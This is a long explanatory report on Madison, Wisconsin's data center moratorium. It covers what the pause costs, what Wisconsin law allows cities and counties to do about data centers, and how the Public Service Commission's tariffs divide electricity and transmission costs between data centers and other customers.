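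Madison decided to write standards, set a deadline and produced a detailed ordinance, which is the best answer to WILL's charge that a moratorium avoids a decision. The charge would be fairer against a government that let the time pass without drafting anything or kept renewing the pause.

The Chamber's narrower complaint, that a year is too long, is stronger. Government Technology reported that Coweta County, Georgia, and Springfield Township, Michigan, had adopted 180-day pauses, and Douglas County, Georgia, a 90-day one. Springfield Township can extend its pause, and a short pause may produce weaker rules. But Madison staff did not present a framework until September, eight months after the vote. The city had little pressure to work faster because no applicants were waiting.

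### What does a pause cost a city with no applicant?

Guo and Seshadri made the most detailed estimate of what a moratorium would cost Wisconsin. They modeled a two-year statewide pause beginning in 2027 and assumed that it would permanently drive away half of the $9.6 billion in pending or paused investment they identified. In their model, the state would lose between $0.2 billion and $1.2 billion in economic output over 10 years. Only the high figure includes an $8 billion proposal in Janesville.

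The economists assume the 50% loss rather than deriving it from earlier moratoriums. They also describe SB 1061, the Senate version of AB 1099, as a 24-month pause, although the bill had no end date. They assume that data centers already operating or under construction could continue, which the bill did not guarantee. Their estimate therefore applies to a milder pause than the one lawmakers proposed.

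The same method gives a cost of zero for Madison because none of the projects on the economists' list was in the city. But a list of announced projects leaves out companies still looking for land, and at least one was looking in Madison. Planning director Meagan Tuttle confirmed to Isthmus in March that the city had heard from Cloverleaf, a start-up interested in putting a data center on Madison's far east side. Cloverleaf arranged the land and utility deals for the Mount Pleasant and Port Washington campuses.

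Cloverleaf's interest was plausible. "We follow power," the company's Aaron Bilyeu said in Insight on Business' *Northeast Wisconsin data center ready, according to developer*, adding that it also follows sales tax exemptions. Madison's eastern edge has both. But Cloverleaf never applied, and Isthmus did not report the project's size or whether the company first contacted the city before or after the moratorium began. A hyperscale campus would also have required combining several parcels.

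Losing such a project harms Madison only if the city should want it. If Cloverleaf was planning a campus like the ones it arranged elsewhere, the city's proposed 75,000-square-foot cap would block it permanently. The moratorium would then have mattered mainly because it kept Cloverleaf from filing under the old rules. Brandon might see that as a lost investment, while the city would see it as what the moratorium was meant to do.

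The moratorium's clearest drawback is that it delays data centers Madison would eventually allow. Brooks said demand from local companies and institutions had encouraged Data Holdings to consider expanding in Milwaukee. If a similar business had wanted to open a 40,000-square-foot data center in a Madison office park in early 2026, it would have had to wait a year or go elsewhere. Guo and Seshadri assume $3.5 million in annual property tax for each $1 billion invested. At that rate, delaying a $50 million data center by a year would cost local governments about $175,000.

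Such projects seem to be rare in Madison, where no existing principal-use data center is large enough for the moratorium to have covered it. The city probably lost little from the pause, though some companies may have chosen other cities without telling Madison.

WILL's point about China carries even less weight against a single city's pause. Guo and Seshadri think a project blocked in Wisconsin is more likely to move than disappear. If it moves to another state, Wisconsin loses the investment but the country keeps the computing capacity. Easier relocation therefore strengthens the economic objection to a local pause while weakening the national security objection. The national security objection could become stronger if so many states and cities adopted pauses that companies had trouble finding sites anywhere in the country.

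## What Wisconsin law lets a city or county do

A city that wants to pause, limit or ban data centers can use only the powers the state has given it. In the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria* (2020), Brian Ohm, who taught land use planning at the University of Wisconsin–Madison for about three decades, called towns, counties, cities and villages "creatures of the State" that need state authority to act. If a court found that Madison had no authority for its moratorium, a developer could apply under the old telecommunications rules.

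### What a city may regulate

Cities get most of their zoning power from section 62.23(7) of the state statutes. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's *City planning*, a council may regulate the height and size of buildings, how much of a lot they cover, the open space around them, and the location and use of buildings and land. Courts must interpret these powers liberally in the city's favor.

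The City of Madison gives a similar list: land uses, building size, lot size, lot coverage, and setbacks from lot lines and neighboring uses. Other city codes cover noise, lighting, stormwater and the quality of sewer discharge. Madison can decide whether a data center may open on a site, but the city says that no Wisconsin municipality may regulate a data center's water use, energy use, energy sources or electric rates, or change the state building code's requirements. A developer can accept further limits in a development agreement, but Boardman Clark, the municipal law firm, notes that such agreements are voluntary contracts.

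Madison also says its zoning code cannot treat AI data centers differently from other data centers. It doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that the statute requires zoning rules to be uniform within each district for each kind of building and use of land. Servers that train an AI model and servers that store payroll records can occupy identical buildings and differ only in their software. A rule about software would also be hard to enforce, because an operator could switch from one kind of computing to the other without changing the building. A council can more safely regulate physical features that often come with AI, such as a very large floor area.

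### Three ways to pause development

Wisconsin municipalities have three main ways to pause development, and the statutes call only one of them a "development moratorium."

| | Temporary zoning amendment | Development moratorium | Interim zoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 62.23(7), by implication | Section 66.1002 | Section 62.23(7)(da) |
| Who can use it | Municipalities with their own zoning | Municipalities that have a comprehensive plan, or are preparing or significantly amending one | Municipalities without a zoning ordinance |
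| What it stops | The approvals named in the ordinance | Rezoning and land division | Changes to existing land uses |
| Expert report | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Public hearing | Required | Required, with 30 days' notice | Not required |
| Longest duration | None stated | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 6 | 2 years |

A development moratorium is the hardest to justify. The municipality must show that it needs the pause to prevent a shortage or overburdening of public facilities, or to address a significant threat to public health or safety. A registered engineer must support the first claim in a written report. An engineer, a physician or a registered nurse can write the report for the second. Current state law also requires the ordinance to exempt projects that would have little or no effect on the problem.

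These conditions date from *2011 Wisconsin Act 144*, whose title describes it as "limiting the authority" of municipalities. Ohm says the Wisconsin Realtors Association got the law passed after interest groups failed to agree on a proposal.

A development moratorium would not have worked well in Madison. The old telecommunications rules allowed data centers in most business areas, so a company converting a warehouse there would not have needed a rezoning or a land division. The city had to withhold the zoning certificate instead. A development moratorium would be more useful on farmland at the edge of a village, where a campus might well need both.

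Madison can't use interim zoning because it already has a zoning ordinance, but many smaller places could. Isthmus cited a 2023 state survey that found no zoning in 253 towns, 104 villages and four cities. Boardman Clark says interim zoning is quick to pass because it needs no hearing or plan commission review. The firm has also heard that developers find unzoned towns near high-voltage power lines especially attractive, so speed may matter there.

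A town under county zoning can also adopt a licensing ordinance based on its general power to protect health and safety. Boardman Clark recommends following *Zwiefelhofer v. Town of Cooks Valley*, in which the court held that a town's licensing rules for mining were not zoning. A licensing ordinance can impose some restrictions on data centers but cannot prohibit them outright.

### Which law supports Madison's moratorium?

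Madison's public explanations of the moratorium don't cite a state statute. The city's *Common Council New Business Summaries* (2025) describes a halt to zoning certificates "pending the enactment of zoning ordinances". The mjbommar inventory lists only the local ordinance as the legal basis.

The moratorium appears to have been adopted under section 62.23(7), since it amended the zoning code and the Plan Commission reviewed it before the council voted. The City of Sheboygan's *Ordinance 1-26-27* (2026), which has a similar size threshold and exemption for servers that support another business, cites that section as its authority, as does the Village of Ashwaubenon's moratorium.

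The difficulty is that section 62.23(7) expressly allows a temporary freeze only in cities without zoning. A developer could argue that the legislature meant to deny that power to cities like Madison. Ohm's account shows that Wisconsin courts had come close to this question by 2020 without settling it:

- In *Lake Bluff Housing Partners v. City of South Milwaukee* (1995), the city had used a resolution to stop building permits for one property. The court questioned whether this was legal but assumed it was for the purposes of the case.
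- In *Lake City Corp. v. City of Mequon* (1996), the Court of Appeals said that all cities arguably had implied authority to impose moratoriums, including those with zoning. It did not decide the point.
- In *Wisconsin Realtors Association v. Town of West Point* (2008), the Court of Appeals upheld a town's pause on land divisions under a generally worded statute. It rejected the argument that the interim zoning provision ruled out other pauses.

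A challenger could also argue that a city should not avoid the 2011 law's requirements for an expert report and a time limit by calling its pause something else. But the law defines a development moratorium as a pause on rezoning or land division, and Madison's measure stops neither. The city can also argue that if it may permanently change the permitted uses in a district, it may do so for a year. Madison's position is therefore fairly strong, though less certain than if a statute expressly allowed this kind of pause.

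*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a national survey of moratoriums, reports that courts usually defer to a local government's reasons for a pause. That deference helps only if the government had the authority to enact the pause. In 1975, Virginia's supreme court voided a Fairfax County moratorium because state law gave the county no express or implied power to impose one.

### How counties got around a state prohibition

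A Wisconsin law from the 2015–16 legislative session explicitly bars county boards from using any of their powers to enact a development moratorium. In the fall of 2025, Dane County Board Chair Patrick Miles wanted a countywide pause on data centers but dropped the idea after county lawyers told him about the ban, Isthmus reported.

Under the same sentence of the statute, however, the ban does not limit any authority a county has to impose "a moratorium that is not a development moratorium". A county can therefore try to pause permits instead of rezonings and land divisions.

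Manitowoc County did this first. WTAQ (2026) reported that the county's proposal would stop it from accepting applications to build data centers and halt "all permits or approvals" for them. Manitowoc County's *Meeting of the County Board of Supervisors* (2026) records that the board passed the proposal unanimously on April 28. Before the vote, supervisors extended the moratorium from 12 months to 18 and limited it to data centers able to manage more than one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. That threshold is low, since 34 hard drives of 30 terabytes each would exceed it.

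Miles then asked Dane County's lawyers to review the question again using Manitowoc's wording, and they concluded that the wording avoided the ban. The Dane County Board approved its own measure on June 4. Dane County (2026) describes an 18-month halt to receiving applications for, or granting, "any zoning permits" for hyperscale data centers in towns under county zoning. County Executive Melissa Agard later signed the measure, according to WisPolitics.

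Ashwaubenon used wording close to Manitowoc's and added that its measure "is not intended to be, and does not, constitute" a development moratorium. As a village, Ashwaubenon could have enacted one, but only with an expert report. The disclaimer shows the village's intent, but a court would probably look at what the measure stops. "All permits or approvals" could include rezonings and land divisions, which a county may not pause, so Dane County's phrase, "zoning permits", is safer.

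Dane County's moratorium may be vulnerable for a different reason. The statute says a county must exercise its zoning powers "through an ordinance", but the board acted by resolution. Manitowoc County passed an ordinance. Ohm advises communities to enact land use moratoriums by ordinance, and Bommarito warns that using the wrong form can void a moratorium. If a developer sued, Dane County might have to show that its resolution rested on some other power or validly applied its existing zoning ordinance.

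Even during a valid county pause on permits, a developer could ask the county to rezone farmland for a data center, and the county would have to consider the request. The board could refuse it on its merits. If the board approved it, the developer could then wait for the pause to end.

### Why the filing date matters

Wisconsin protects developers from rule changes made after they apply. In the *Lake Bluff* case, the court held that a developer who submits a building permit application that fully complies with the rules in force gains a vested right, which later zoning changes cannot take away. The Wisconsin Legislature broadened this protection in 2013. Under its *Limitation on development regulation authority*, a local government must judge an application for any project approval, including a zoning or driveway permit, by the rules in effect when it receives the application, unless it and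 the developer agree otherwise.

Madison could face this problem early in 2027. Suppose the moratorium expires on January 24 and the new ordinance doesn't take effect until February 3. If a company applies on February 2 to build a 200,000-square-foot data center in a business district, the city must judge the application by the old telecommunications rules, even if its review takes months. If the company applies a day later, the city must refuse the application under the new 75,000-square-foot limit.

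If the company that applied on February 2 describes the full scope of its project in its first application, the city must use the rules in effect that day for every later approval, including the building permit. If it describes only part of the project, the new rules could apply when it seeks approval for the rest.

An incomplete application might also keep a project under the old rules. The city has 10 working days to tell the applicant what is missing, and the application cannot expire until at least 60 days after filing. A company could therefore submit incomplete plans during the gap and finish them after the new ordinance took effect. Even a gap of a few days is risky for Madison if a developer has a site ready.

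The same law helps the city during the moratorium. The moratorium is one of the rules in force, so an application made on January 20, 2027 for a covered data center would fail. The company would have to apply again after the moratorium ended.

Data centers that are already operating have separate protection. Boardman Clark explains that a use that was legal when it began can continue even if a later zoning change prohibits it. A new ban would therefore not close a hyperscale campus that had already opened.

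### Can a city ban data centers outright?

Boardman Clark says Wisconsin municipalities can use zoning to prohibit data centers. But Sheboygan City Administrator Casey Bradley and Alderman Alanza Grawien told The Business News that state statutes prevent a complete ban because data centers are legal businesses.

The law firm has the better argument. Section 62.23(7) lets a council restrict the use of land for trade and industry, and it doesn't require the council to make room for every lawful business. When the legislature wants to protect a particular use, it generally names it. The same section forbids cities to prohibit forestry that follows accepted practices. Ohm's list of uses with state or federal protection includes large livestock farms, wind farms, large solar installations and telecommunications facilities, but not data centers. The telecommunications protections mainly concern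 equipment such as cell towers, so they probably don't cover data centers, even though Madison used to label them "telecommunications centers."

The Sheboygan officials may have meant only that a city cannot turn away a company that meets its rules. This is largely true where a city makes data centers a conditional use, which requires individual approval. If the applicant meets or agrees to meet every condition, the city must grant the permit. The city also needs substantial evidence for each condition it imposes, and residents' dislike of a project is not enough. Reviewing data centers one at a time, as opponents of Milwaukee's moratorium proposed, may therefore give a city less power to refuse them than setting a clear limit in advance.

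A ban would still have to fit the city's comprehensive plan and be reasonably related to public welfare. Madison's proposal is easier to defend than a complete ban because it allows smaller data centers, and state law expressly lets cities limit the size of buildings.

The proposal may need more than a simple majority, however. State law requires two-thirds of a council's members to approve a "down zoning" ordinance, such as one that reduces the permitted uses of land. Madison's limits probably qualify in at least some districts, because the old rules are much looser. Approval would then take 14 votes on the 20-member council, and an absence would have the same effect as a vote against. The moratorium passed without opposition, so the threshold may not matter unless alders divide over the details.

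### Could Madison extend its pause?

Madison says a short extension is possible. The limit of one extension of up to six months applies to development moratoriums, so it probably doesn't bind Madison directly, but it is still a useful guide to what the legislature considers reasonable. Ohm advises keeping any moratorium as short as its planning task allows.

That advice would allow a few extra weeks to finish an ordinance already before city committees, but not the additional year that some residents requested in November. Madison also says it can't prolong the pause to wait for state rules. Sheboygan's ordinance, as introduced in May, was riskier. It gave "anticipated changes to state law" as one reason for the pause and would have ended the pause after a year or when new rules took effect, "whichever is later". If the council never adopted rules, the pause could have continued indefinitely.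 The version Sheboygan passed in July lasts 12 months, with a possible six-month extension.

The US Constitution does not rule out a modest extension of the moratorium. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that two moratoriums that stopped almost all development for 32 months did not automatically require compensation for landowners. Owners can still seek compensation under a test that weighs the effect on their property. Such a claim would be hard to win in Madison because the moratorium stops only one use of the land.

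Timing is the greater obstacle to an extension. The moratorium is part of the zoning code, so the council would have to amend the code to change the end date. That requires published notice over two weeks, a public hearing and a referral to the Plan Commission. The council can act without the commission's recommendation only after 60 days, so alders can't leave the decision until the last days of January. The extension would also need careful wording, because the moratorium ends when an amendment on data centers takes effect, and the extension would itself be such an amendment.

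### Lawsuits and changes in state law

A company whose application Madison had refused would be the most obvious plaintiff, but no company has applied. A trade group might sue instead, as the Wisconsin Realtors Association and the Wisconsin Builders Association did in *West Point* over a general pause on land divisions. Bommarito reported in April 2026 that moratoriums were being litigated in several places around the country.

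The legislature could settle the question by giving cities clear authority to pause data centers or by taking that authority away. Neither party's main data center bill in the last session would have taken it away, but Wisconsin lawmakers have limited local control over other kinds of development. Starting in 2028, cities and villages will have to approve a rezoning for housing within 90 days if the request meets certain conditions, including that the local plan already designates the area for housing. A similar law for data centers could override Madison's limits, even if the city had adopted them properly.

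## Who pays for the electricity

The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin (PSC) decides what data centers pay for power, while cities control where they can go. According to *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026), the commission's summary of its April 24 vote, utilities must serve the customers in their territories, and the commission has no say over whether a data center opens. In May 2026, it issued a final order setting the terms on which We Energies sells electricity to data centers. We Energies will supply Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant and the Vantage campus in Port Washington.

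### How a data center can lower or raise other bills

Many of a utility's costs, such as those for power plants, wires and offices, stay the same however much electricity it sells. A large new customer that can use existing equipment shares those fixed costs, which lowers the price for everyone else.

Madison Gas and Electric (MGE), the city's utility, argues in *Powering Data Centers* that the smaller data centers it already serves use the existing grid and reduce rates by spreading fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. Data centers also run around the clock, so they steadily use equipment that a utility built for the few hours when demand peaks.

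The argument appeals to utilities in a state like Wisconsin, where the Wisconsin Policy Forum found that electricity demand had leveled off. When sales are flat, any increase in fixed costs raises the price of each kilowatt-hour. But flat demand also gave utilities little reason to add capacity, so they may not have enough to spare for a campus that needs 1,300 megawatts.

If a utility has to build power plants and lines for a data center, other customers' bills can go up. The figures below are for a hypothetical utility that charges every customer the same rate and sells 20 million megawatt-hours a year before the data center arrives. The data center uses another 5 million a year, equivalent to about 570 megawatts running constantly, and a household uses 8 megawatt-hours a year.

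| Illustrative case | Yearly fixed costs | Electricity sold | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour | Household's yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1 billion | 20 million MWh | $50 | $400 |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $1.05 billion | 25 million MWh | $42 | $336 |
| Data center needs new plants and lines | $1.4 billion | 25 million MWh | $56 | $448 |
| Data center closes after the utility builds them | $1.4 billion | 20 million MWh | $70 | $560 |

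The household saves $64 a year if the grid has spare capacity and pays $48 more if it doesn't. The worst result is if the data center closes early, because the remaining customers must pay for plants they may not need. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale if the data center opens but uses much less power than its owner forecast. If the data center pays the whole $400 million a year for its new plants and lines, the household still pays $400.

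Utilities charge different rates to different classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories. Regulators divide costs among the classes using formulas that may count each class's yearly electricity use, peak demand and number of customers. A data center's demand is steady, so a formula that relies on peak demand assigns it less cost per kilowatt-hour than it assigns to households that all turn on air conditioners at once.

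Households can face a much larger rate increase than the utility's average, depending on how costs are divided among customers. In its latest request, We Energies asked to raise its base electric rates by 4.6% in 2027 and 4.5% in 2028, or about 9.3% in total, according to The Daily News' *Wisconsin regulators approve lower rate hikes for We Energies and WPS* (2026). WisBusiness' *MON AM News* (2026) put the requested increase for residential customers at 15.2%.

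### What the PSC changed in We Energies' proposal

We Energies applied in March 2025 for two linked tariffs, which set rates and contract terms. One covers "very large customers". The other covers "bespoke resources", power plants that the utility builds or dedicates to serve particular customers.

The main dispute was over an option called "capacity-only". WisPolitics reported that data centers choosing it would have paid 75% of the construction costs of new plants, while other customers paid the remaining 25% and all the fuel costs. Under the alternative, "full-benefits", data centers would pay the entire cost and receive the benefits, including revenue from selling surplus power.

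At a hearing in February, dozens of residents criticized data centers' possible effects on rates and renewable energy (Wisconsin Examiner, 2026). The Sierra Club wanted data centers to pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they needed, a position it repeated in its *Statement on the Public Service Commission's Preliminary Decision* (2026). The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers, sought stronger financial guarantees. Clean Wisconsin argued that the proposal would shift costs to families and small businesses and limit the use of cheaper clean energy.

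Some groups wanted the PSC to reject the proposed tariff altogether. The NAACP's *Comment regarding 6630-TE-113* (2026), filed for a coalition, objected that companies had planned many data centers without community input. But rejecting the tariff would not have stopped the projects. The PSC pointed out that, without a new tariff, large data centers would have received electricity with no conditions designed specifically to protect existing customers.

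Commissioners approved the tariffs after making several changes:

| Term | We Energies' proposal | PSC decision |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 500 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Minimum contract | 10 years | 15 years |
| Data center's share of dedicated plants | 100%, or 75% under capacity-only | 100% |
| Transmission charge | Based on actual use | Based on projected or actual use, whichever is higher |
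| Collateral | Utility could waive it | No waiver for companies rated below A- |

One of the most important changes is the lower threshold, which the PSC said would bring smaller data centers under the tariff and further shield existing customers from data center costs. New power plants also typically need the commission's approval once they reach 100 megawatts, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. We Energies' largest existing customer uses less than that, said Tom Content, head of the Citizens Utility Board, so the tariff applies to the new campuses without changing existing factories' rates. Clean Wisconsin said the PSC also made the tariff mandatory above the threshold, so a data center can't choose an ordinary industrial rate even if that would be cheaper.

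The PSC also ordered more public reporting on the tariffs and on We Energies' agreements with data centers. It created a way to adjust the terms later and allowed data centers to subscribe to power sources outside Wisconsin, which may make it easier to find wind and solar power.

State law gave the PSC a basis for these changes. In a filing that quotes the May 21 order, Clean Wisconsin (2026) cites a statute that bars the PSC from approving a market-based rate if it would harm the utility's shareholders or customers not on that rate. In the order, the PSC says data centers could add "half or more" to We Energies' existing system within five years. It also acknowledges that no historical data show how customers of this size affect other customers' rates.

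Brett Korte, Clean Wisconsin's attorney, said the decision would lower bills for families in We Energies' territory. That is reasonable if he meant lower than under the utility's original proposal, but bills may not fall below their current level.

### Oracle's objection to posting collateral

A long contract protects other customers only if the company that signed it can pay. The PSC therefore required data center operators with a credit rating below A- to post cash or letters of credit, which We Energies could use if an operator ran into financial trouble. The Citizens Utility Board was concerned that the proposed safeguards would not always apply to every data center. Commissioners shared that concern but did not require collateral from every operator. Instead, they raised the rating needed for an exemption and removed the utility's power to waive the rule.

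The change immediately affected Oracle, which was rated BBB. According to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026), the subsidiary involved in Port Washington would have to provide more than $100 million a year in cash deposits or letters of credit.

In June, We Energies, Vantage and the developer Cloverleaf asked the PSC to loosen the rule and exempt Oracle. The utility said Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before creditors or other customers faced any losses. It also warned that the rule could keep other sound companies out of Wisconsin, and named Intel, Tesla and Micron as companies with BBB ratings (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). Clean Wisconsin replied that Oracle's heavy borrowing and falling share price made the collateral necessary.

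Oracle sued the PSC on June 19. Oracle claimed that the requirements could push the Port Washington project elsewhere (Kaeding, 2026, *Oracle Sues Wisconsin Regulators Over Data Center Financing Rules*). The PSC let the deadline for reconsidering the rule pass in July, and Oracle moved to drop the case on August 17.

Oracle dropped its lawsuit even though S&P had lowered its credit rating to BBB- on July 9, Kiefer (2026) reported in *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*. We Energies' chief executive, Scott Lauber, had meanwhile told investors that the collateral rule did not threaten the project. Oracle's decision to stay is fairly good evidence that strict financial terms won't necessarily drive away a campus already under construction, but it is weaker evidence about companies still choosing a state.

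### What happens if a data center leaves early

The 15-year minimum gives We Energies a long time to recover its costs, but a gas plant can run for 30 years or more. If a data center left after year 15, its agreement for that plant would have to cover the remaining cost, or the utility would need another buyer for the power. The PSC considered this possibility, and if a plant built for data centers stopped serving them, other customers would pay a lower return on equity, the profit that shareholders earn on their investment. Shareholders would bear part of the loss, though other customers could still have to pay for the plant itself.

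Some states also charge a company for ending its contract early. LexBlog describes rules in Minnesota that require a data center to give at least 24 months' notice and pay a termination fee. The PSC's summary of the Wisconsin decision, which isn't exhaustive, lists no such fee. If a fee is small, a company might prefer to pay it and leave behind a power plant with decades of payments remaining.

Collateral may not cover all the costs if a company goes bankrupt. We Energies' proposed Red Oak Ridge plant in Kenosha County would cost more than $1 billion, about 10 times the yearly security that Oracle expected to provide. Companies with credit ratings of A- or better post no collateral, so other customers depend on those companies remaining able to pay.

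### Why power lines are harder to charge for

The PSC has less control over high-voltage transmission lines because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides how utilities divide the lines' costs. American Transmission Company (ATC), Wisconsin's largest transmission utility, bills local utilities, which pass the charges on to their customers.

WisPolitics reported that, under federal law, utilities can't bill data centers for transmission until the centers start drawing power. If ATC finishes a line in January and the data center opens in September, other customers may have to pay for the line in the meantime. Once the data center opens, the PSC's minimum charge requires it to pay for all the transmission it said it would need, even if it uses only half. Commissioners rejected a proposal to charge data centers for their full projected demand immediately, because it might have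 intruded on FERC's authority.

Commissioner Marcus Hawkins called the minimum charge a "very minimal step in the right direction." He noted that the charge doesn't help customers of other Wisconsin utilities who share the cost of the same transmission system. Those customers probably include households in Madison. A size limit on data centers in the city can't protect them from paying for part of a line built for Port Washington.

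ATC has proposed a way to charge for the period between a line's completion and a data center's opening. In late July, ATC and We Energies asked the PSC to approve an agreement for Microsoft's campus, and ATC filed related plans with FERC. Schulz (2026) reported in *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs* that ATC would start charging We Energies for the requested capacity as soon as the new equipment went into service, and We Energies would pass the charge on to Microsoft. The agreement would last for 15 years after ATC finished the last piece of equipment.

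ATC says it will require similar agreements for any project that requires more than $100 million in transmission construction or demands more than 100 megawatts. But both Microsoft and customer advocates told regulators that ATC's plan fell short (Kiefer, 2026, *Microsoft, ratepayer advocates challenge ATC plan for data center transmission costs*). Microsoft had already asked the PSC in June to clarify how changes to the federal rules would affect its bills.

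### The Port Washington line and the landowners in its path

The largest test is ATC's plan to connect the Port Washington campus to the grid. The project would include new and rebuilt high-voltage lines and up to five substations across six counties. The PSC accepted ATC's application as complete in December 2025 but revoked that decision on August 6, 2026, so the company had to start again.

Schulz (2026) reported in *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan* that ATC had filed or refiled 564 documents since the PSC accepted its application. PSC chair Summer Strand said the changes prevented staff from doing their jobs and made it hard for the public to take part. ATC said the commission had never before revoked its acceptance of an application. Commissioners objected to the state of the application and did not rule on whether the line should be built.

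ATC filed a new application in mid-September. *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin’s Costliest Ever* (Schulz, 2026) reported a new estimate of $2.48 billion to $2.72 billion, up from $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion in July. About $1.1 billion of that would pay for a system to stabilize the grid when the data center's demand changes suddenly. Without the system, the estimate would be about $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion, close to July's range, so the system probably accounts for most of the increase.

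According to the application, Oracle will pay for the stabilizing system and other customers will pay nothing toward it. Content cautioned that FERC will decide whether that happens. Even if Oracle pays, other customers could share the cost of the rest of the project, depending on how FERC and the PSC treat ATC's proposed charges.

ATC had hoped to start construction in December 2026 and finish by the end of 2027, about when We Energies is supposed to have power ready for the campus. The PSC had a year to decide the first case after accepting the application. A similar schedule for the new case would push the decision into the second half of 2027, leaving almost no time for construction before that deadline.

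*Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over* (Tomich, 2026) reported that landowners in southeast Wisconsin had organized against the line. WILL's eminent domain fight in Ozaukee County is part of the same conflict. Utilities in Wisconsin generally can't condemn land for a major line until the PSC has certified the project, so the restart also gives landowners more time.

The landowners have a stronger complaint than they would against an ordinary line that serves a whole region, because ATC said in its filings that it needed this project to supply a new data center. Supporters can answer that utilities have a duty to serve every customer, and that new equipment may strengthen the grid for others. Better billing rules wouldn't settle this conflict, because even if Oracle paid the line's full cost, a farmer who didn't want to sell would still have towers across the fields.

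### Gas plants and their emissions

According to Content, the Port Washington campus could eventually need 3,500 megawatts, up from 1,300 in its first phase. Clean Wisconsin estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center can use as much energy as a million Wisconsin homes, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year per home if the data center runs constantly at full power. Clean Wisconsin's estimate is higher than Boardman Clark's, which compares the 1.3-gigawatt campus to half a million homes, but close to Kiefer's figure of roughly a million.

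By the same conversion, the campus would use as much electricity at full size as 3.5 million homes. Wisconsin has about 2.5 million households, so Clean Wisconsin's earlier claim that two projects would use far more energy than all the state's homes combined is plausible for completed campuses. The claim doesn't apply to the campuses when they first open, and servers rarely draw their maximum power all year.

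The PSC expects new or upgraded gas plants to meet most of the state's added demand. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At that rate, powering a constantly running 1.3-gigawatt campus entirely with gas would emit about 4.6 million metric tons a year, about as much as a million typical cars. Wind, solar or nuclear power would lower that total, while older, less efficient gas plants would raise it.

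Making a data center pay for a gas plant does not reduce the plant's emissions. The full-cost rule may affect which plants utilities build, because a company that pays for all the fuel has reason to prefer cheaper sources. A data center could also ask for a dedicated solar farm. But if the company wants power soon and at all hours, and can afford gas, the tariff allows a gas plant. Regulators would have to address emissions and water use when they review each plant, or lawmakers could set a renewable energy requirement.

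### Madison's utility has a proposal, not a tariff

MGE asked the PSC in July for its own tariff for customers that need at least 100 megawatts. As of December 1, MGE's website still described the rate as applying "if approved". Madison therefore does not yet have a special rate for very large data centers.

MGE modeled its proposal on tariffs the PSC had already approved. It would require the customer to sign a 15-year agreement, provide 10-year demand forecasts, and pay for energy, transmission, maintenance and the plants needed to serve it. A separate bespoke tariff would let a company subscribe to all or part of a particular plant, such as a solar farm, and pay the same share of its costs. MGE says customers who left early would still have some obligations, but its public summary doesn't give an exit fee or the credit rating at which a customer would have to post collateral.

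The proposal would probably not apply to any single data center that Madison plans to allow, because a 75,000-square-foot building might draw 15 to 60 megawatts, below the 100-megawatt threshold. Its owner would pay MGE's ordinary rates for large businesses. Other customers might benefit if the existing grid had room, as in the second row of the illustrative table. But if several such buildings together required a new substation or power plant, the special tariff would not automatically protect other customers from the cost.

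MGE's threshold would matter more for a campus elsewhere in its territory. The company says its rate would keep a data center in the Madison area from raising other customers' electric bills. No customer has used the rate, so this is a prediction, and it doesn't cover lines built for another utility's data centers.

Meta's campus in Beaver Dam has different terms because Alliant Energy will serve it. In an announcement published by WisPolitics, the PSC reported a May 7 decision on an individual service agreement between the utility and the data center. One commissioner said Alliant needed a clear public tariff with consistent rules for future data centers (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, 2026). Individual agreements can protect other customers too, but their terms are harder for outsiders to compare.

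### Have data centers already raised We Energies' rates?

On November 5, the PSC approved base electric rate increases for We Energies of 3.9% in 2027 and 3.5% in 2028. The Daily News reported that a typical residential customer will pay about $7 to $8 more a month in 2027, and another $6 to $7 in 2028. These increases do not by themselves prove that households are already paying for the data center campuses.

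The known details of the decision don't support that conclusion. WisBusiness reported that commissioners reduced what customers would pay for closed coal plants and for cost overruns at a solar and battery farm. They also cut the utility's guaranteed profit below its current 9.8% return on equity. None of these is a cost of serving a data center. Commissioner Kristy Nieto said Wisconsin electric bills had risen 24.6% since 2020. That period began well before the large campuses needed power, so other costs probably explain most of the increase.

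Still, the list of items the PSC trimmed doesn't fully explain the increase it approved. Some of the increase could come from transmission or from plants that We Energies would have delayed or made smaller without data centers. To find that share, analysts would need the detailed cost studies behind the final rates and an estimate of what the utility would have built without the campuses. Comparing household bills before and after a data center opens would not be enough, because fuel prices, storms and old coal plants also affect bills.

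The reports that the PSC ordered could eventually provide much of the evidence, if they include:

- What each data center pays, and what the utility spends on plants and power lines to serve it.
- Its actual demand compared with its forecast.
- How much of each dedicated plant's cost remains unpaid, and how much collateral the utility holds against it.
- Transmission charges to customers of every utility that shares the lines, including those outside We Energies' territory.

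If data centers' payments consistently cover both their dedicated plants and their share of the grid, other customers' rates should be no higher than they would have been without the projects. If the payments fall short, someone else has to cover the difference. Figures from the first few years will need to be read carefully, because a tariff that works well while a data center is growing can still leave customers with a large bill if the data center closes.

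Utilities buy fuel and some of their power in markets that extend beyond Wisconsin. If data centers across the region push up those prices, households could pay more even if every data center pays its own bill in full. Complete billing data would not capture this effect, and neither a Wisconsin tariff nor a moratorium in one city can prevent it.

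## Water, noise and land

Electric rates affect customers across a utility's territory, but a data center's noise, water use and replacement of fields affect the people near it. Much of the evidence on these effects consists of developers' projections. Wisconsin's first hyperscale AI data center, Microsoft's in Mount Pleasant, became fully operational only in June 2026, according to CBS 58's *Data center deep dive*.

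### How cooling trades water for electricity

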